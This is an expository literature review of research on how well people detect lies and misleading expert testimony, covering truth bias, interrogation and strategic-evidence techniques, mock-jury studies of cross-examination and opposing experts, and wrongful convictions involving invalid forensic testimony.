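Judges were far less likely to suspect speakers who seemed competent (−0.59), but apparent competence had almost no relationship with actual lying (−0.02). The second figure rests on little data, only three studies with 90 speakers in all. If it is roughly right, a dishonest expert benefits from seeming competent, even though that impression doesn't help judges detect lies.

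Even the weak signs may partly reflect publication bias. Brennen and Magnussen (2022), in *The Science of Lie Detection by Verbal Cues*, describe simulations in which researchers were slightly more likely to publish positive results. With that bias, the existing findings looked just as they would if people could not use any verbal or nonverbal signs to spot a lie. Hartwig and Bond concluded that teaching judges what to look for should achieve little, and that changing the situation so that liars and truth-tellers behave differently should achieve more. Their conclusion does not depend on whether the weak signs are real.

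### Truth-default theory

Judges in these experiments called about 56% of statements true when only half were. Psychologists call this tendency to judge more statements honest than the evidence warrants *truth bias*. Bond and DePaulo attribute it partly to reluctance to call a statement a lie, because doing so makes a serious accusation against the speaker.

Levine's truth-default theory gives a different explanation. People ordinarily accept what they hear without considering whether the speaker is honest, until something prompts suspicion, such as an obvious motive to lie or a conflict with known facts. *Experts close to perfect in determining truth in interrogations* (Medical Xpress, 2014) quotes Levine's argument that this habit is useful because most communication is honest, but that it leaves people open to occasional deceit.

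The truth default differs from truth bias. A patient who never wonders whether a surgeon is lying is in the default state. A juror who wonders but still believes too many witnesses has left the default state but shows truth bias. Levine says truth-default theory covers both cases.

Researchers in ordinary experiments can't observe the default because they tell people to look for lies. Clare (2014), in *Outcome Relevant Involvement as a Motivation for Spontaneous Veracity Judgment*, cites earlier work in which people in typical laboratory settings seldom judged honesty unless prompted. The 56% may therefore understate how often people believe others in daily life, as Bond and DePaulo also suggested.

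*A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) re-examines Bond and DePaulo's data from the standpoint of this theory, focusing on truth bias, the *veracity effect* (people's greater accuracy with truths than with lies) and the effects of the usual design, in which half of the statements are lies. That design makes trust look worse than it is in most settings, because someone who believes everything scores only 50%. A one-point gain in accuracy on truths raises overall accuracy as much as a one-point gain on lies in these experiments, but nine times as much where nine statements in ten are true.

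Overall accuracy may still be the wrong measure when a single lie can do great harm. A patient who trusts every surgeon will usually be right but will have no protection from a surgeon who recommends a needless operation.

### Judging by detail alone

Verschuere, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection*, tried to simplify the task for judges by telling them to ignore a speaker's manner and rate only how detailed the statement was. Someone who really spent the last 15 minutes walking around a campus can report what they saw, while a liar has to invent details and risks contradiction with each one.

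In several of the nine studies, students described their recent movements on campus. The honest ones had only walked around, while the liars had just staged the theft of an exam and pretended they had done nothing unusual. People who judged honesty however they liked rated the truths and the lies almost the same, but those who rated only how detailed the statements were gave the truths clearly higher ratings.

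Verschuere and colleagues turned these ratings into verdicts by averaging several people's ratings of each statement, then applying the cutoff that worked best in one study to another. This classified 65% to 67% of statements correctly when people had rated detail, and 50% to 52% when they had rated honesty. In another study, four interviewers questioned 44 people and followed a fixed rule of believing anyone whose account scored at least 6 out of 10 for detail. They correctly judged 91% of the truth-tellers and 67% of the liars, or 79% overall.

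Ratings of how much speakers averted their gaze barely distinguished liars from truth-tellers, while ratings of how detailed their statements were, based on the same videos, distinguished them well. These findings fit poorly with Hartwig and Bond's claim that judges already respond to the right signs. At least with these statements, unguided judges failed to use useful information that was available to them.

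However, the statements suited the rule. In the transcripts for one study, the truthful accounts contained 38 details on average and the false ones 26, a difference of 0.96 standard deviations. Vrij, Palena and colleagues (2021), in *The relationship between complications, common knowledge details and self-handicapping strategies and veracity*, cite a typical difference of 0.55 and report that practitioners often say the total number of details is no use to them.

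Verschuere and colleagues also argued that one good sign works better than several. In their last two studies, people who considered only detail were right 59% and 66% of the time, compared with 54% and 59% for people who also considered signs such as emotion and admitted gaps in memory. Zickfeld and Elbæk (2025), in *A comment on "The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection"*, repeated the comparison with 549 people:

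| Instructions | Verschuere and colleagues | Zickfeld and Elbæk |
|---|---|---|
| Detail alone, no fixed rule for deciding | 59% | 62.4% |
| Several signs, same study | 54% | 64.2% |
| Detail alone, with a fixed rule | 66% | 67% |
| Several signs, same study | 59% | 64.2% |

In the version with a fixed rule, the advantage shrank from about seven points to three. Zickfeld and Elbæk count this as a successful replication, but in their Bayesian analysis the data were only 1.23 times as likely if there was a real difference as if there was none. Without the fixed rule, the advantage disappeared. The evidence that attention to detail can help is therefore better than the evidence that judges should ignore everything else.

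Success rates between 60% and 70% would also be hard to use in a single case. Brennen and Magnussen illustrate this with criterion-based content analysis, a checklist of features, such as detail, that supposedly mark accounts of real experiences. Courts in many countries admit it as evidence. Even on a favourable estimate of its power, an assessor who wanted to catch 95% of lies would also reject 75% of true statements, and one who wanted to reject only 1% of true statements would catch fewer than 9% of lies.

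They add that experiments may make all such methods look more accurate than they are in practice. A participant who reads a dozen alibis learns what counts as detailed in that set, while a police officer with one alibi has nothing to compare it with.

### Questioning that obtains confessions

A judge who can ask questions can actively look for deception. In *Active Deception Detection*, Levine (2014) recommends gathering facts against which to check a statement, asking questions that make lies easier to recognise, and encouraging people to admit the truth. Conversation alone is not enough, since Bond and DePaulo found that people who talked with a speaker were no better at detecting lies than people who only watched.

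*Expertise in Deception Detection Involves Actively Prompting Diagnostic Information* (Levine, Clare and colleagues, 2014) tested skilled questioning. Students played a difficult quiz for cash with a partner who secretly worked for the researchers. The experimenter left the room, giving them a chance to look at the answers. An expert interrogator then questioned each of 33 students and correctly identified every cheat. In a second experiment, five US federal agents conducted 89 interviews in their own ways and correctly judged whether cheating had occurred in 87 of them (97.8%).

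Other students then watched recordings of the interviews. In the second experiment, the 34 viewers were right 93.6% of the time. For the first experiment, *Decades of lie detection research has been unrealistic* (Jarrett, 2014) gives the accuracy of the 136 student viewers as 92.7%, but the study's own abstract and the press release that Medical Xpress published both give 79.1%. The lower figure is more reliable, and it is still far above the usual 54%.

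Jarrett's article better explains how the questioners succeeded. In the first experiment, the interrogator asked students how they knew the answers, how somebody might cheat, and what their partner would say when questioned next. The interrogator also threatened an investigation if they had cheated to sabotage the study, and suggested that cheating for money wouldn't be so bad. Only four of the 33 students had cheated. All four confessed, and nobody confessed falsely.

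Someone who merely believed the confessions and assumed everyone else was honest would therefore have scored 100%. Even someone who called all 33 students honest would have scored 88%.

In the second experiment, cheating had occurred in 40 of the 89 cases, and the agents obtained confessions in 34 of those. A simple rule of believing the confessions and trusting everyone else would have been right in those 34 cases and in the 49 without cheating, or 83 of 89 (93%). The agents were right in 87. The students who watched a sample of these interviews scored almost exactly what they would have scored by following the rule, so confessions could explain nearly all of their success. The students in the first experiment, who scored 79%, were evidently not just following the rule.

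Getting a cheat to confess is a better result than guessing correctly, so this doesn't make the questioners less skilled. But the experiments provide little evidence about what happens when a liar refuses to confess.

Another quiz experiment with professional interviewers found much lower accuracy. In *Effects of Veracity, Modality, and Sanctioning on Credibility Assessment*, 243 people played a trivia game with a partner who encouraged them to cheat. The interviewers got confessions from 58% of the liars when the experimenter had approved the lying and 79% when the experimenter had not, but their overall accuracy ranged from 45% to 67%. Levine says in the press release that bad questions can push accuracy below chance and make honest people look guilty. The near-perfect scores may therefore depend heavily on who asks the questions and how.

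### Using evidence to expose contradictions

Hartwig and Bond describe an experiment in which every suspect had touched a briefcase, but only the guilty ones had stolen a wallet from it. When interviewers began by saying they had found the suspect's fingerprints on the briefcase, innocent and guilty suspects both gave plausible reasons for having touched it, such as moving it while looking for something. Observers could not tell the true explanations from the false ones.

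Other interviewers kept the fingerprints secret and asked whether the suspect had seen or touched a briefcase. Innocent suspects had no reason to deny it, but guilty suspects often denied it, contradicting evidence they didn't know about. Researchers call this technique the *strategic use of evidence*.

Hartwig et al. taught some police trainees to let a suspect give a free account before introducing the evidence. 82 trainees then interviewed 82 mock suspects. Those with the training correctly judged whether the suspect was lying 85.4% of the time, against 56.1% for the rest. The trained interviewers asked different questions, and the liars they interviewed contradicted the evidence more often. Brennen and Magnussen, who are sceptical of most lie-detection methods, consider this approach the best current advice for practitioners, with the evidence introduced late and gradually.

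Without outside evidence, a questioner can still compare a person's statements with one another. This works less well than people might expect, because liars often prepare one story and repeat it, while honest people reconstruct events from memory and make small mistakes. Masip, Martínez and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Detect Deception from Evasive Answers and Inconsistencies across Repeated Interviews*, used interviews designed to make it difficult to repeat a prepared story.

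Half of the 48 suspects had committed a mock crime, and the other half had carried out innocent tasks. All of them claimed to have done the innocent tasks, and the guilty ones had been able to request information about those tasks beforehand. Interviewers demanded quick answers to 16 questions, some about minor matters such as the number of chairs in an office. A week later, without warning, the suspects faced the same questions again. Liars changed their answers more often and gave more evasive ones, such as "I don't remember".

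The original interviewers were right only 54% of the time. Each had conducted either the first or the second interview with a given suspect, but not both, so they could not notice changes between the two. Masip and colleagues then gave transcripts of both interviews, side by side, to 475 students and 142 police officers. Readers given no instructions were right about 75% of the time. Those told to count inconsistencies, evasive answers or both were right between 60% and over 90% of the time, and did best when they combined the two.

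The readers used signs that had already worked with these same 48 suspects, so the highest scores may not carry over to new suspects. But the uninstructed readers did much better than the interviewers without any special knowledge, and it is easy to provide a written record that lets a judge compare answers.

### How far the results apply to expert advocates

Most of these lies concern what the speaker did: where a student walked, whether a player cheated, who took a wallet. An honest speaker can draw on memory for details that a liar must invent. An engineer lying about why a bridge collapsed doesn't need to invent a memory, and can surround the false conclusion with plenty of accurate technical detail. The detail rule might then favour whichever expert had prepared more thoroughly. Verschuere and colleagues limit their result to accounts of remembered events, and warn that liars with more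 at stake might add details to seem credible.

Some researchers study lies about opinions, which are closer to what a dishonest advocate tells. *Assessing lying about opinions* describes an interview in which people first give reasons for their stated opinion and then reasons against it. The researchers expect honest people to argue noticeably more eloquently for the view they really hold. A professional advocate, who has practised arguing for whichever side is paying, might argue both sides equally well.

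The speakers in these experiments are also seldom experts. They are usually students talking about ordinary activities, so the people judging them can use everyday experience to decide whether a story about waiting at a bus stop makes sense. Laypeople facing an expert lack this advantage. Most jurors, for example, have no comparable experience with which to assess a claim about how quickly steel corrodes inside concrete.

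The successful questioners had further advantages. Levine's interrogators knew what kind of cheating was possible and when it could have happened. The police trainees who had received training held evidence that the suspects did not know about. A judge who lacks information about the subject often has no such evidence and may not recognise an expert's contradictions. Access to the speaker's earlier statements would help with some contradictions, but an expert can be consistent and still be wrong.

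In research cited by Bond and DePaulo, people who described how they had discovered real lies rarely mentioned the liar's behaviour when telling the lie. More often the discovery took days, weeks or months and involved physical evidence or other people. Jurors cannot wait that long, so they depend on the opposing lawyers to find the evidence beforehand and use it in cross-examination.

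## Mock trials with cross-examination and opposing experts

Jurors seldom question witnesses themselves. In common-law trials, the opposing lawyer cross-examines witnesses in front of the jury, and courts expect this to expose lies and mistakes that jurors would otherwise miss. The American legal scholar John Henry Wigmore called cross-examination the "greatest legal engine ever invented for the discovery of truth", and several Supreme Court justices have quoted him.

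Griffin (2024), in *False Accuracy in Criminal Trials*, argues that this confidence is misplaced and harms defendants. Griffin points out that witnesses in films often break down and confess under questioning, but witnesses in court rarely do. A skilful lawyer can still discredit testimony or create reasonable doubt, but Griffin objects to treating the mere chance to question a witness as proof that the testimony is reliable. Griffin also criticises courts for continuing to trust demeanour.

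According to Griffin, judges sometimes admit doubtful evidence because the defence will be able to cross-examine. They may also read the right to confront witnesses narrowly, so that a defendant can question a witness but doesn't get the reports and resources needed to do it well. Appeal courts then cite the cross-examination as a reason not to examine trial errors.

Researchers study whether cross-examination helps jurors by using *mock juries*, which are groups of research participants who read, hear or watch a trial and give a verdict.

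### Witnesses who lied about a theft

*Does Cross-Examination Help Jurors Detect Deception?* (Greathouse, 2009), a doctoral dissertation at the City University of New York, tested cross-examination on witnesses who were really lying. According to its National Science Foundation grant record, *Does Cross-Examination Uncover Deception?*, the project was the first research on whether traditional cross-examination helps jurors judge truthfulness.

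In the first stage, 127 students each went on a scavenger hunt with a partner who secretly worked for the researchers. The partner found a wallet and either put it back or pocketed it. A few minutes later, 20 students could not correctly say which had happened, and another was unwilling to testify. The other 106 became witnesses. Greathouse told some of them to tell the truth and others to lie, so the prosecution and the defence each had both honest and dishonest witnesses. Four jurors would watch each witness, and witnesses who convinced three of them could win $100 in a raffle.

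The cross-examiner had one damaging piece of information, which was that a security camera had recorded the witness and the defendant standing beside the wallet. Greathouse compared three treatments:

- Some witnesses faced a traditional cross-examination. Lawyers' manuals recommend a strong attack at the start, so the cross-examiner opened with the footage.
- Others faced a version based on the strategic use of evidence, the interviewing technique that had helped police trainees catch liars. The cross-examiner first asked where everyone had been standing and mentioned the footage only at the end.
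- The rest were not cross-examined.

Greathouse then edited the testimony into half-hour trials and showed them to about 420 jury-eligible members of the public. Their honesty ratings did not differ significantly between liars and truth-tellers, whichever treatment the witness had received. They responded to what the witness said rather than to whether it was true, putting the probability of guilt at 56% on average when the witness accused the defendant and 47% when the witness cleared him.

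Liars found the late disclosure more uncomfortable than the traditional version, and truthful witnesses were more likely than liars to offer an explanation for the footage. Jurors rated witnesses' consistency at 6.2 on a nine-point scale after the late disclosure and 8.2 after the traditional version, but they didn't use this difference to identify the liars.

The choice of evidence may partly explain the result. Honest and dishonest witnesses had all stood beside the wallet, so the footage was compatible with either story. A witness who denied being there looked evasive, but the denial revealed little about whether the defendant had taken anything. The research assistant who played the cross-examiner also followed a script and could not pursue a weak answer. The experiment had 106 witnesses, only about 18 for each combination of honesty and treatment, so it could have missed a modest benefit.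 It is better evidence against Wigmore's sweeping claim than against any benefit at all.

### Mistaken witnesses and changed answers

Cross-examination is also supposed to expose honest mistakes. Greathouse describes a 1979 experiment by Wells, Lindsay and Ferguson in which some witnesses had correctly identified a thief from photographs and others had picked an innocent person. The cross-examiner used either leading questions, which suggest the answer, or more open ones. The final column below shows how often jurors would be right if half of the witnesses were mistaken.

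| Type of question | Accurate witnesses believed | Mistaken witnesses believed | Jurors' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading | 84% | 73% | 55.5% |
| Open | 76% | 86% | 45% |

Leading questions worked better, but jurors still believed nearly three-quarters of the mistaken witnesses. In 1989, Lindsay, Wells and O'Connor ran a similar study in which lawyers and third-year law students questioned the witnesses. Jurors were about as likely to think the defendant guilty when the witness was wrong as when right, and the questioners' experience made no difference.

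Questioning can also make the testimony itself less accurate. Valentine and Maras (2011) showed people a film of a crime and took their statements. Four weeks later, a trainee barrister tried to get each of them to change four specific answers. The barrister got 73% of them to change at least one, and the accuracy of their statements fell by 26%. In an experiment by Kebbell and colleagues (2010), witnesses who were asked questions with double negatives and similar constructions were 41% less accurate than those who were asked simple ones.

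In two later experiments with adults, negative and double-negative questions sometimes lowered witnesses' accuracy, but leading questions did not, and sometimes they improved it. Witnesses were most likely to improve if they were already good at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. A challenge could prompt them to give up a guess while keeping an answer they were sure of.

Children are more easily led. In *Intermediaries and cross examination resilience in children*, 94% of children aged 6 to 11 agreed with at least one of seven false suggestions from a barrister. Children agreed less often when a trained intermediary helped them.

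If honest witnesses also back down, a retraction is weak evidence of a lie. An experiment with children aged 6 to 11 shows the problem. Each child played computer games with a parent. At the researchers' request, half of the parents coached their children to report two activities that had never taken place, while the other children actually did them. When an interviewer challenged the children in the style of a cross-examination, the lying children gave more accurate answers than before, but the truthful children became less accurate, and the answers did not distinguish the two groups.

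Suppose a challenge makes 40% of liars and 40% of truthful witnesses change their stories. A juror who thought a witness was equally likely to be lying or honest should still think so after the witness changes their story. The challenge helps the juror only if it makes liars change their stories more often than truthful witnesses.

Gentler questioning might avoid this difficulty. In *Assessing the Veracity of Children's Reports*, Saykaly (2015) used cross-examinations that avoided leading questions but made children aged 9 to 12 work harder, for example by recounting events in reverse order. Adults who watched correctly judged whether the reports were true 49.4% of the time after the initial questions and 52.3% after the cross-examination. They got better at judging the false reports, but their overall accuracy stayed close to chance.

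### Cross-examining a scientific expert

In the mock trials with experts described below, one expert relies on sound research and another on flawed research, and the researchers test whether jurors notice. The researchers did not ask anyone to lie, and an expert who relies on a badly designed study may sincerely believe it, so these experiments measure how well jurors evaluate evidence rather than how well they detect deceit. Evaluating evidence is still an important part of the judge's problem, but the experiments leave out the expert who knows the weakness in their evidence and tries to hide it. Actors reading a script also cannot improvise a misleading answer. Trials that ended in wrongful convictions provide evidence about experts who did mislead a court.

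American courts depend on jurors being able to tell when a more knowledgeable advocate is deceiving them. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court made trial judges responsible for keeping unreliable science out of court and said that cross-examination and contrary evidence would limit the harm if some got through. The psychologist Margaret Bull Kovera has spent much of her career testing these assumptions and reviews the results in the Association for Psychological Science's *Making Science Clear in Court*.

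Judges and lawyers did poorly at telling sound research from flawed research. Kovera and a colleague asked judges whether they would admit a psychologist's testimony about sexual harassment at work, and varied the quality of the study behind it. Some versions lacked a *control group*, which shows what would have happened anyway. The quality of the study made no difference to the judges' decisions. Lawyers saw the same materials, and 95% said they would ask the court to exclude the testimony, however good the study was. They were as likely to question the design of the sound study as that of the flawed ones.

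If lawyers attack sound and flawed studies equally often, an attack is no evidence of whether a study is flawed, though a juror might reasonably take it as a sign that something is wrong. The juror has to evaluate the criticism itself, which cross-examination was supposed to make easier.

Cross-examination by a lawyer who understands the science can sometimes help jurors spot flaws in scientific evidence. In one experiment that Kovera reviews, it enabled jurors to recognise that a study lacked a control group. In others, cross-examination did not help them recognise that a study failed to measure what it was meant to measure, or that a psychological test gave unreliable scores. A missing control group may be easier to explain. A lawyer can say in one sentence that nobody checked what happened without the treatment, but jurors need more background to follow a dispute over whether a questionnaire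 measures intelligence.

Cross-examination can also discredit an expert unfairly. Greathouse describes an experiment by Kassin, Williams and Saunders (1990) in which a lawyer asked a psychologist whether colleagues thought poorly of the psychologist's work. The question lowered the expert's credibility even when the expert denied the suggestion or the lawyer withdrew the question after an objection. A similar insinuation about a rape complainant did not lower her credibility. Jurors may depend more on reputation when they cannot assess the testimony itself.

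### A strong expert against a weak one

In *Individual versus group decision making*, Salerno, Bottoms and Peter-Hagene (2017) tested attacks on an expert's reputation separately from attacks on the expert's evidence. They divided 192 students into 32 juries of six. Each jury listened to a recorded trial in which a man blamed his colon cancer on exposure at work to industrial chemicals called PCBs. One expert described a study in which PCBs caused cancer in rats, and the other described a study that found no such link.

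The strong study had a control group and a realistic way of exposing the rats, and a journal had published it after peer review. The weak study had none of these strengths. Salerno and colleagues gave the strong study to the plaintiff's expert in half the trials and to the defence's expert in the other half. They also gave the two experts similar credentials, fees and records of testifying.

Every jury heard lawyers attack both experts over these personal matters. Half of the juries also heard a cross-examination that exposed the flaws in the weak study. Jurors gave a private verdict, discussed the case for up to half an hour, and then gave a private verdict again. They also rated each expert's credibility from 1 to 6, with these average results:

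| What the cross-examination covered | Expert | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal matters and the flaws in the weak study | Strong | 4.52 | 5.07 |
| | Weak | 4.45 | 3.52 |
| Personal matters only | Strong | 4.64 | 4.76 |
| | Weak | 4.88 | 4.36 |

Before discussion, jurors who had heard about the flaws still rated the experts almost equally. Afterward, they rated the strong expert 1.55 points higher, compared with 0.40 points among jurors who had heard only the personal attacks. The substantive cross-examination seems to have given the juries something useful to discuss, rather than changing most jurors' minds as they listened.

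The effect on verdicts was smaller. Salerno and colleagues combined each juror's verdict and confidence into a score on a 22-point scale, where 22 meant complete confidence in the verdict that the strong study supported. Jurors who had heard about the flaws scored only about one point higher, both before discussion (16.3 against 15.3) and after it (17.5 against 16.5).

Salerno and colleagues also concluded that discussion helped only when jurors had heard about the flaws. The simple averages don't show this, since both groups improved by about 1.2 points. They based the conclusion on a statistical model that accounts for *need for cognition*, or how much a person enjoys demanding thought. In that model, jurors with a low need for cognition became less accurate during discussion if they had heard only the personal attacks. That decline narrowly missed statistical significance, so it is suggestive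 at best.

### How juries reached the accurate verdict

Of the 32 juries, 13 unanimously chose the verdict that matched the strong study. About a fifth (six or seven) ran out of time. That leaves 12 or 13 that unanimously chose the other verdict, so the juries that agreed were right about half the time.

A verdict counted as right if it matched the strong study, which found a link between PCBs and cancer in half of the trials and no link in the other half. The score therefore measures whether a jury followed the better evidence, not whether it discovered the truth about PCBs. In a real case, the better study can reach the wrong conclusion while a worse one reaches the correct one by chance.

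When the jurors discussed the experts, 80% of their comments were about the research and 14% were about personal matters such as credentials and fees. Juries that devoted a larger share of their comments to personal matters were more likely to reach the accurate verdict, although Salerno and colleagues had expected talk about the research to help.

This is surprising, because the researchers had made sure that the personal information gave no clue to which study was better. They suggest that it helped because jurors could use it to persuade each other. A juror who already favoured the strong expert because of the control group might win over a less interested colleague by adding that the other expert often testified for companies. In the juries that had heard about the flaws, other jurors rated the strong expert's supporters as more persuasive when those supporters made more comments of this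 kind. The weak expert's supporters were rated as less persuasive the more such comments they made.

The statistical evidence for the effect on whole juries is weak, because there were only 32 juries and the 95% confidence interval runs from slightly below zero to well above it. The researchers also observed the comments rather than assigning them, so some other feature of these juries could explain the result. If the explanation is correct, it is only partly reassuring. Irrelevant remarks helped because the people making them were already right, and in a different jury such remarks might help someone who is wrong.

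A smaller experiment gave more favourable results for discussion. In the Fahs-Beck Fund's *Mock jurors' judgments about opposing scientific experts* (2021), 55 college students heard a civil trial with one high-quality and one low-quality expert. Half of the students heard both experts cross-examined, and the other half heard no cross-examination. After the students deliberated, their ratings of the defendant's culpability moved towards the high-quality expert's position. Students with a low need for cognition moved more, especially if they had heard no cross-examination.

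Discussion apparently made up for the missing cross-examination for these students. That is hard to reconcile with the decline that Salerno and colleagues reported among similar jurors. The personal attacks may explain the difference. All of Salerno's jurors heard them, and they may have distracted the less reflective ones, while the comparison group in the smaller experiment heard none. With only 55 students, the difference could also be due to chance.

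More importantly, the experiments agree that cross-examination did not help by making people distrust every expert. In the smaller one, it worked by changing what students thought of the low-quality expert, but not the high-quality one.

### Discernment or general scepticism

An opposing expert could improve jurors' judgment by explaining what is wrong with a flawed study. But simply seeing two experts disagree might instead convince jurors that the science is unsettled and that neither expert deserves much trust. Researchers cannot tell these effects apart if they test only a flawed study. The invented ratings below illustrate this, using jurors' trust in the original expert on a scale from 1 to 10.

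| | Original expert has a sound study | Original expert has a flawed study |
|---|---|---|
| No opposing expert | 7 | 7 |
| Opposing expert makes jurors discerning | 7 | 4 |
| Opposing expert makes jurors sceptical | 4 | 4 |

With a flawed study, trust falls from 7 to 4 among both discerning and sceptical jurors, and the opposing expert appears to have done a good job. The two groups differ only when the study is sound, because discerning jurors continue to trust it while sceptical jurors mark it down too. In signal-detection theory, discernment increases *d′*, the jurors' ability to tell good studies from bad, while scepticism only makes them more ready to disbelieve.

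Lora Levett and Margaret Bull Kovera used this design in an experiment published in 2008. Participants read a trial transcript in which the defence's expert relied on either a valid or an invalid study. Some versions had no opposing expert, while in others the prosecution called one who either gave standard opposing testimony or specifically addressed the first expert's methods.

Testimony from an opposing expert made jurors sceptical, and they gave more guilty verdicts. This happened whether the defence's study was valid or invalid, and whether or not the opposing expert had addressed its methods.

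Levett (2005), in *Evaluating and improving the opposing expert safeguard against junk science*, reports three further studies, which used a sexual harassment trial, research on children's suggestibility, and a murder trial. A conventional opposing expert again made people doubt all of the expert testimony. Levett also tried some improvements and found that they might help but needed more testing.

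Jurors did become more sensitive to the quality of the research in a later experiment, which Kovera published with a colleague in 2015. The opposing expert used a visual demonstration to explain each flaw and show how it undermined the first expert's conclusion. Just hearing that a study has a flaw may not be enough for a juror who can't tell whether the flaw matters.

The ratings collected by Salerno and colleagues are consistent with this. Every jury in their experiment heard two opposed experts, so we can't tell from it what adding the second one achieved. But hearing both was clearly not enough for jurors to tell them apart, since jurors rated them about equally at first. Only jurors who had heard the flaws explained and had then discussed them with other people rated the two experts clearly differently.

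General scepticism does the most harm when disbelieving both sides' experts favours one side. In Levett and Kovera's trial, discounting both experts removed the defence's scientific evidence but not the rest of the prosecution's case, which would explain the extra convictions. In a debate where a judge must choose between two advocates' answers, distrusting both equally would favour neither answer and leave the judge at the unaided baseline.

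### Whether the parties or the judge should ask the questions

All of these experiments assume an *adversarial* procedure, in which the parties choose the evidence and question each other's witnesses. In an *inquisitorial* procedure, the judge or another official directs the investigation and does most of the questioning. Supporters of adversarial trials argue that a party with something to win will look harder for information the other side is hiding, while critics reply that it will also hide information of its own.

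The economist Michael Block and colleagues (2000) ran a laboratory experiment in which one party knew something that would damage its case. They compared questioning led by the decision-maker with questioning by the parties themselves. More of the hidden information came out under the decision-maker's questioning if the opponent had no idea what was being hidden, but more came out when the parties questioned each other if the opponent had some clue to it.

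This result fits the disclosure models, in which competition protects a naive buyer only if a rival holds proof of the damaging fact. Any opponent has a motive to expose a deception, but one with a clue also knows what to ask about and has a reason to keep asking. Debate experiments usually give both advocates the same material, which is close to the best case for adversarial questioning. Questioning may be much less effective for a defendant facing a company's engineers or a patient suing a hospital.

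Greathouse's experiment contains a further hint that an opponent is not always the best questioner. The research assistant who played the lawyer for the witness's side spent about ten minutes preparing each witness. Among witnesses who accused the defendant, this assistant rated the liars as more dishonest than the truth-tellers, but the cross-examiner, who met the witnesses only after they had rehearsed, did not. The comparison involves just two people, and one may have been the better judge. But the friendly lawyer had also heard an unrehearsed version of the story and could compare it with the testimony. A jury normally never hears that version, and the lawyer who does works for the side that called the witness.

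## Records of experts misleading laypeople outside the laboratory

Real disputes have consequences that mock trials lack, such as prison sentences, but usually nobody ever establishes the truth in them. Exceptions include cases in which DNA tests show that a jury convicted the wrong person, and studies in which researchers take a problem to an expert when they already know the correct solution.

### Forensic experts in the trials of innocent people

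In 1979, an Illinois jury convicted Gary Dotson of rape. An analyst for the prosecution had testified that Dotson and the man who left the semen both had type B blood, which 11% of white people share. The analyst didn't tell the jury that the accuser was also type B. The sample contained her fluids as well as the semen, so all the type B substances could have come from her, and the semen could have come from any man. Ten years later, Dotson became the first convicted person in the United States to be cleared by DNA testing.

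Suppose a juror thought, based on the other evidence, that Dotson was as likely as not to be the source. If only 11% of other men would match, the blood evidence raises that probability to about 90%. Correctly understood, the blood evidence leaves it at 50%. A lawyer could have explained the problem to a jury in two sentences, but only a lawyer who understood blood typing would have known to ask about the accuser's type.

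Garrett and Neufeld (2009), in *Invalid Forensic Science Testimony and Wrongful Convictions*, looked for more cases like Dotson's. They identified 156 people cleared by DNA tests whose trials had included forensic testimony, and obtained 137 of the transcripts. They called testimony invalid if its conclusions misstated the data or had no data behind them. Prosecution analysts gave invalid testimony in 82 of the 137 trials (60%). The invalid testimony came from 72 analysts at 52 laboratories, practices and hospitals in 25 states, so a few rogue experts can't account for it.

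The most common error, in 48 trials, was presenting uninformative evidence as incriminating, as in Dotson's case. Some analysts made up numbers. One testified that there was a 1 in 10,000 chance that two hairs from a crime scene came from someone other than the defendant, although nobody has adequate data on how common the microscopic features of hair are.

Trained judges could be misled too. In one case without a jury, the judge remarked that 42% of people shared the relevant blood characteristic, "so that doesn't nail it down". The judge was cautious but still relied on the wrong number, because the test could not have excluded any man.

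Garrett and Neufeld draw no conclusions about whether the analysts knew their testimony was wrong, and poor training could explain much of it. But some cases went beyond honest error. An Oklahoma court ordered a new trial for one defendant because the analyst Joyce Gilchrist had altered and fabricated laboratory reports. Forensic evidence had been concealed in 13 of the 137 cases.

The FBI reviewed its own examiners' testimony about hair. According to the Innocence Project's *FBI Agents Gave Erroneous Testimony*, by April 2015 the review had covered 268 trials in which this testimony incriminated the defendant, and examiners had made erroneous statements in 257 of them (96%). At least 35 of the defendants received death sentences, and the FBI found errors in 33 of those cases. *FBI Testimony on Microscopic Hair Analysis Contained Errors* (2015), a news release from NACDL, an association of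 American defence lawyers, adds that 26 of the 28 examiners had made erroneous statements in testimony or laboratory reports.

The FBI chose these cases because hair evidence had linked the defendant to the crime, whether or not the defendant was innocent. The review's results therefore suggest that invalid testimony was not limited to wrongful convictions. They don't show how many of the defendants were innocent or how much weight jurors gave to the hair evidence.

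### Opponents who never appeared

Garrett and Neufeld found that defence lawyers in these trials rarely cross-examined the prosecution's analysts about their invalid claims, although every defendant had the right to challenge them. Defence experts testified in only 19 of the 137 trials (14%), and courts routinely refused to pay for such experts. Judges seldom helped when the defence did object. The Montana Supreme Court, for example, rejected one man's challenge to invalid blood evidence partly because another analyst had put the odds of a chance hair match at one in 10,000, a figure that also had no data behind it.

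The defence experts who did appear gave valid testimony and often pointed out the other side's mistakes. One told the jury it was an "absolute medical certainty" that the semen did not come from the defendant, Gerald Davis, but the jury convicted him. These 19 trials do not show that opposing experts are useless, because a defendant whose expert persuaded the jury would have been acquitted and so left out of the study.

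Most of these jurors heard only one side's expert, so they were more like someone with a single adviser than like a judge in a debate. Their mistakes are therefore weak evidence against the idea that a well-informed opponent helps, and better evidence for Griffin's complaint that courts treat the opportunity to cross-examine as if it were an effective challenge. The right to oppose an expert does little for someone who can't afford another expert and doesn't know what to ask. Debate experiments always supply a second advocate, so their results don't apply to a procedure that only allows one.

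### Deception that leaves no record

Exonerations can't show how often juries see through misleading testimony. Suppose experts mislead the court in the trials of 1,000 innocent people, and juries see through the testimony in 900 trials and convict in the other 100. If DNA tests later clear 20 of the people convicted, a researcher who studies exonerations will find 20 trials in which the jury failed and none in which it succeeded. The researcher would also find only failures if juries had seen through the testimony in just 100 of the 1,000 trials.

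Many failures also never come to light, so archives omit experts who deceived people and were never caught. Of the 137 exonerated people, 128 had been convicted of crimes involving sexual assault, which often leave biological evidence that a laboratory can test years later. Robbers usually leave no such evidence, so a person wrongly convicted of robbery may never be able to prove their innocence.

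The transcripts also don't show that invalid testimony caused the convictions. Most of the juries had other evidence, often from an eyewitness. Dotson's accuser had identified him, and the jury might have convicted him even if the analyst had described the blood evidence correctly.

### Services whose quality the buyer cannot judge

Researchers can avoid this selection problem by creating the case themselves. They have done so mainly in markets for *credence goods*. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, define these as goods and services whose buyers may see whether they benefited but can't judge whether they received what they needed. For example, a driver knows that the car runs again but not whether a cheaper repair would have been enough.

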